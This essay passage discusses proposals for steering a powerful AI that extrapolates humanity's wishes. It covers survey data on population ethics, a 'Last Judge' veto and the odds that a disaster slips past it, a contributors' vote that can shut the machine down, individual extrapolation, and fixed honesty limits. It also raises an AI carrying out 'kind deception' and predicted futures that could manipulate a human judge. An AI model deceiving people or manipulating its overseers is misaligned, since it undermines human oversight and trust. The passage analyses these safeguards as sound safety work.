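| The happy people are | The unhappy people are | Share that participants required to be happy | Share at which the two balance |
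|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

Giving suffering a fixed extra weight can't explain these averages. When the happiness was extreme and the unhappiness mild, participants required 62 times as many happy people as an exact balance needs. But when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, they accepted a world in which suffering greatly outweighs happiness. Different people answered each version, and some may have understood "mild" differently. Many probably just felt that a good world should have a comfortable majority of happy people.

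Participants tended to prefer a higher average even when raising it meant adding new suffering people to a miserable world. For example, adding one person at −90 to a world of ten people at −100 raises the average to about −99.1. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the better total became stronger. Someone who objected to a standard because it would not add the suffering person would therefore be relying on a view that reflection tends to weaken.

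This kind of reflection may lead people to conclusions they would reject. In Parfit's example, caring more about total welfare means moving towards B, and the same reasoning, applied repeatedly, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. That conclusion may be correct, and people may resist it because they are bad at taking large numbers into account. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people would pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. But someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion can reply that she understands the numbers and doubts that worlds should be compared by adding up welfare.

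### A judge who can only say yes or no

The simplest protection against a terrible outcome is to have someone review the predicted result first. Yudkowsky calls this person the Last Judge. The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, could only approve or veto the result, because the power to make detailed changes would in effect let the judge decide humanity's future.

Arbital illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build such a machine. If they look at the result, they may be so horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle that they override it. If they refuse on principle to look, an unnoticed fault may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the judge can't tell the programmers what to change.

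The number of attempts matters as well as the amount of information. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three, but thinks that anyone who goes through 16 solutions looking for a good one is in danger of choosing the result. Too many attempts also make the judge less reliable as a safeguard. Suppose that a faulty method produces nothing but disasters and the judge fails to recognise one in 20, with each mistake independent of the others. The chance that a disaster gets through is 5 per cent with one attempt, and

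1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

with three. With 16 attempts it is about 56 per cent.

A judge is most useful against disasters that anyone would recognise, such as a world of paperclips. Judging is harder when an outcome looks much better or worse than it is, because the judge must then tell justified horror from prejudice, which people in 1800 could not do. Yudkowsky imagines the judge seeing weeping parents alongside wise philosophical arguments for what had happened to their children, and admits that he would not judge ten such cases correctly himself. A predicted future may even be dangerous to look at, because it could contain things that manipulate the viewer's mind.

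Cederborg argues in a later post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, that adding a judge doesn't make it less urgent to work out what the machine should aim at. He thinks nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a good aim from one whose success would be far worse than extinction. The judge can prevent a bad outcome but can't supply a better one, so the builders need a safe alternative in case the judge stops the machine.

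### A vote for the people who built the machine

Arbital's answer to the selfish 90 per cent is a vote by the project's contributors. It would work as follows:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It separately extrapolates the contributors' wishes, weighted by how much each person contributed, and uses them only to accept or reject the result for everyone.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated mind that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
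4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes accept or reject this new result. If they reject it too, the machine shuts down.

Arbital's proposal is also designed to stop people from bargaining over the vote. The machine extrapolates everyone's wishes without taking into account any worry about the check. The check then tests only whether the contributors would find the outcome intolerable, so that they can't reject a tolerable one in the hope of getting something better for themselves.

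This would stop the selfish majority from torturing artificial people if the contributors object. It would probably stop Cederborg's fanatics too, since the contributors could reject the bargain and the machine would then leave out the fanatics' cruelty. According to Arbital, there is some poetic justice in this, because people who would ignore everyone else if they had power can hardly complain when the contributors ignore them.

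The vote helps only if the contributors are better than the majority. If 90 per cent of humanity is selfish at heart, it is unclear why the people who build powerful machines should mostly come from the other 10 per cent. If they don't, they will approve the torture. The vote also gives them a privilege that Yudkowsky originally wanted to deny them. He wrote in 2004 that off switches were allowed and steering wheels were not. Accepting or rejecting the result is an off switch, but leaving out selected parts of people's minds comes close to steering.

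Much also depends on how strictly the machine excludes people at step 3. Nine in ten of Batson's students gave themselves the better task when nobody was watching. Excluding everyone with a similar weakness would leave few people, while excluding only those who would ignore others completely might leave in many who would do great harm for modest gains.

### A separate extrapolation for each person

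Another way to protect minorities is not to combine people's views at all. Each person's improved wishes would control their own life, and no majority could overrule them. Yudkowsky accepts that people may eventually choose to live this way, but he opposes starting with it because no collective procedure would remain to correct the arrangement. Any mistake in the rules about who counts as an individual, or how individuals may affect each other, would become permanent. A collective procedure could still decide to give individuals control later.

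Yudkowsky's clearest example is a six-month-old baby. The baby's parents want it to become an adult, but the baby has no such wish. If a machine improved the baby's wishes and acted on them, it might produce a vastly more capable baby instead of a grown human. People with Alzheimer's disease might also no longer have wishes complex enough to include recovering. Yudkowsky suspects that 95 per cent of people would want to overrule such extrapolations, and that this tyranny of the majority might not be a bad thing. He admits that if strict libertarians are right, his collective procedure is wrong.

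The objection about permanence is strong, but it also applies to the worst results of a collective procedure, because a majority that has deprived everyone else of any further say is unlikely to correct its mistake.

Individual extrapolation also protects only those who already count as individuals. A selfish man with his own share of the world's resources could use it to create artificial people and torture them, and he would no longer need anyone's vote. Stopping him requires a general rule about what people may do to those they create. Individual extrapolation cannot decide whether A+ is better than A either, because the additional million people have no wishes to extrapolate until somebody decides that they should exist.

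### Limits that no wish may override

The remaining option is to forbid some things regardless of what people would want on reflection. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose fixed requirements for AI systems, under which a system should be competent at solving people's problems but may do so only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. If improved humanity would approve of a kind deception, a machine following CEV would carry it out, but these requirements would forbid it.

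They defend the limits as means that nearly everyone needs, whatever their aims, much as Rawls defended goods such as liberty and income. They also argue that CEV already depends on accuracy and competence, since it is defined by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They think each requirement has a test outside people's preferences. For example, accuracy can be tested against reality, and honesty against a system's own estimates of what is true.

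These tests can show whether a system meets a requirement, but not whether that requirement should override everything else. If a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, Kazeev and Phan would let the machine refuse to answer but not lie, even if only a lie would save the victim. Most people believe that one should lie in such a case, and they might still believe it after any amount of reflection. If so, the ban on lying would lead to an outcome that people would reject, even though it was meant to prevent such outcomes.

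The limits would also do little against a selfish majority. Kazeev and Phan use "lawful" to mean respecting predictable rules that apply to everyone alike, and such a rule could allow everyone to torture artificial people. They want separate safety limits on requests that are legal but harmful. They also say their commitments would keep a machine from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. Accurate information about the harm might sometimes prevent such endorsements, but none of the four requirements forbids cruelty itself.

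A list of rights would forbid such an outcome directly. Yudkowsky expects that people's improved selves would write such a list into whatever replaces CEV, but he refuses to write one himself because he thinks at least three of his first ten rights would be wrong. The American constitution of 1800 supports his caution, since it required the return of escaped slaves. If that clause had been permanent, later moral progress could not have removed it.

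But some rights are riskier to fix in advance than others. People would regret a ban on torturing people for fun only if their views improved in a very strange way, so fixing that ban in advance carries little risk and would protect against both the fanatics and the selfish majority. The ban would have to cover artificial people too, so someone would have to decide in advance which beings can suffer. A fixed ban on the Repugnant Conclusion would be much harder to justify, because it would force humanity to give up one of Parfit's other judgements for good before anyone knew which of them people would give up after more thought.
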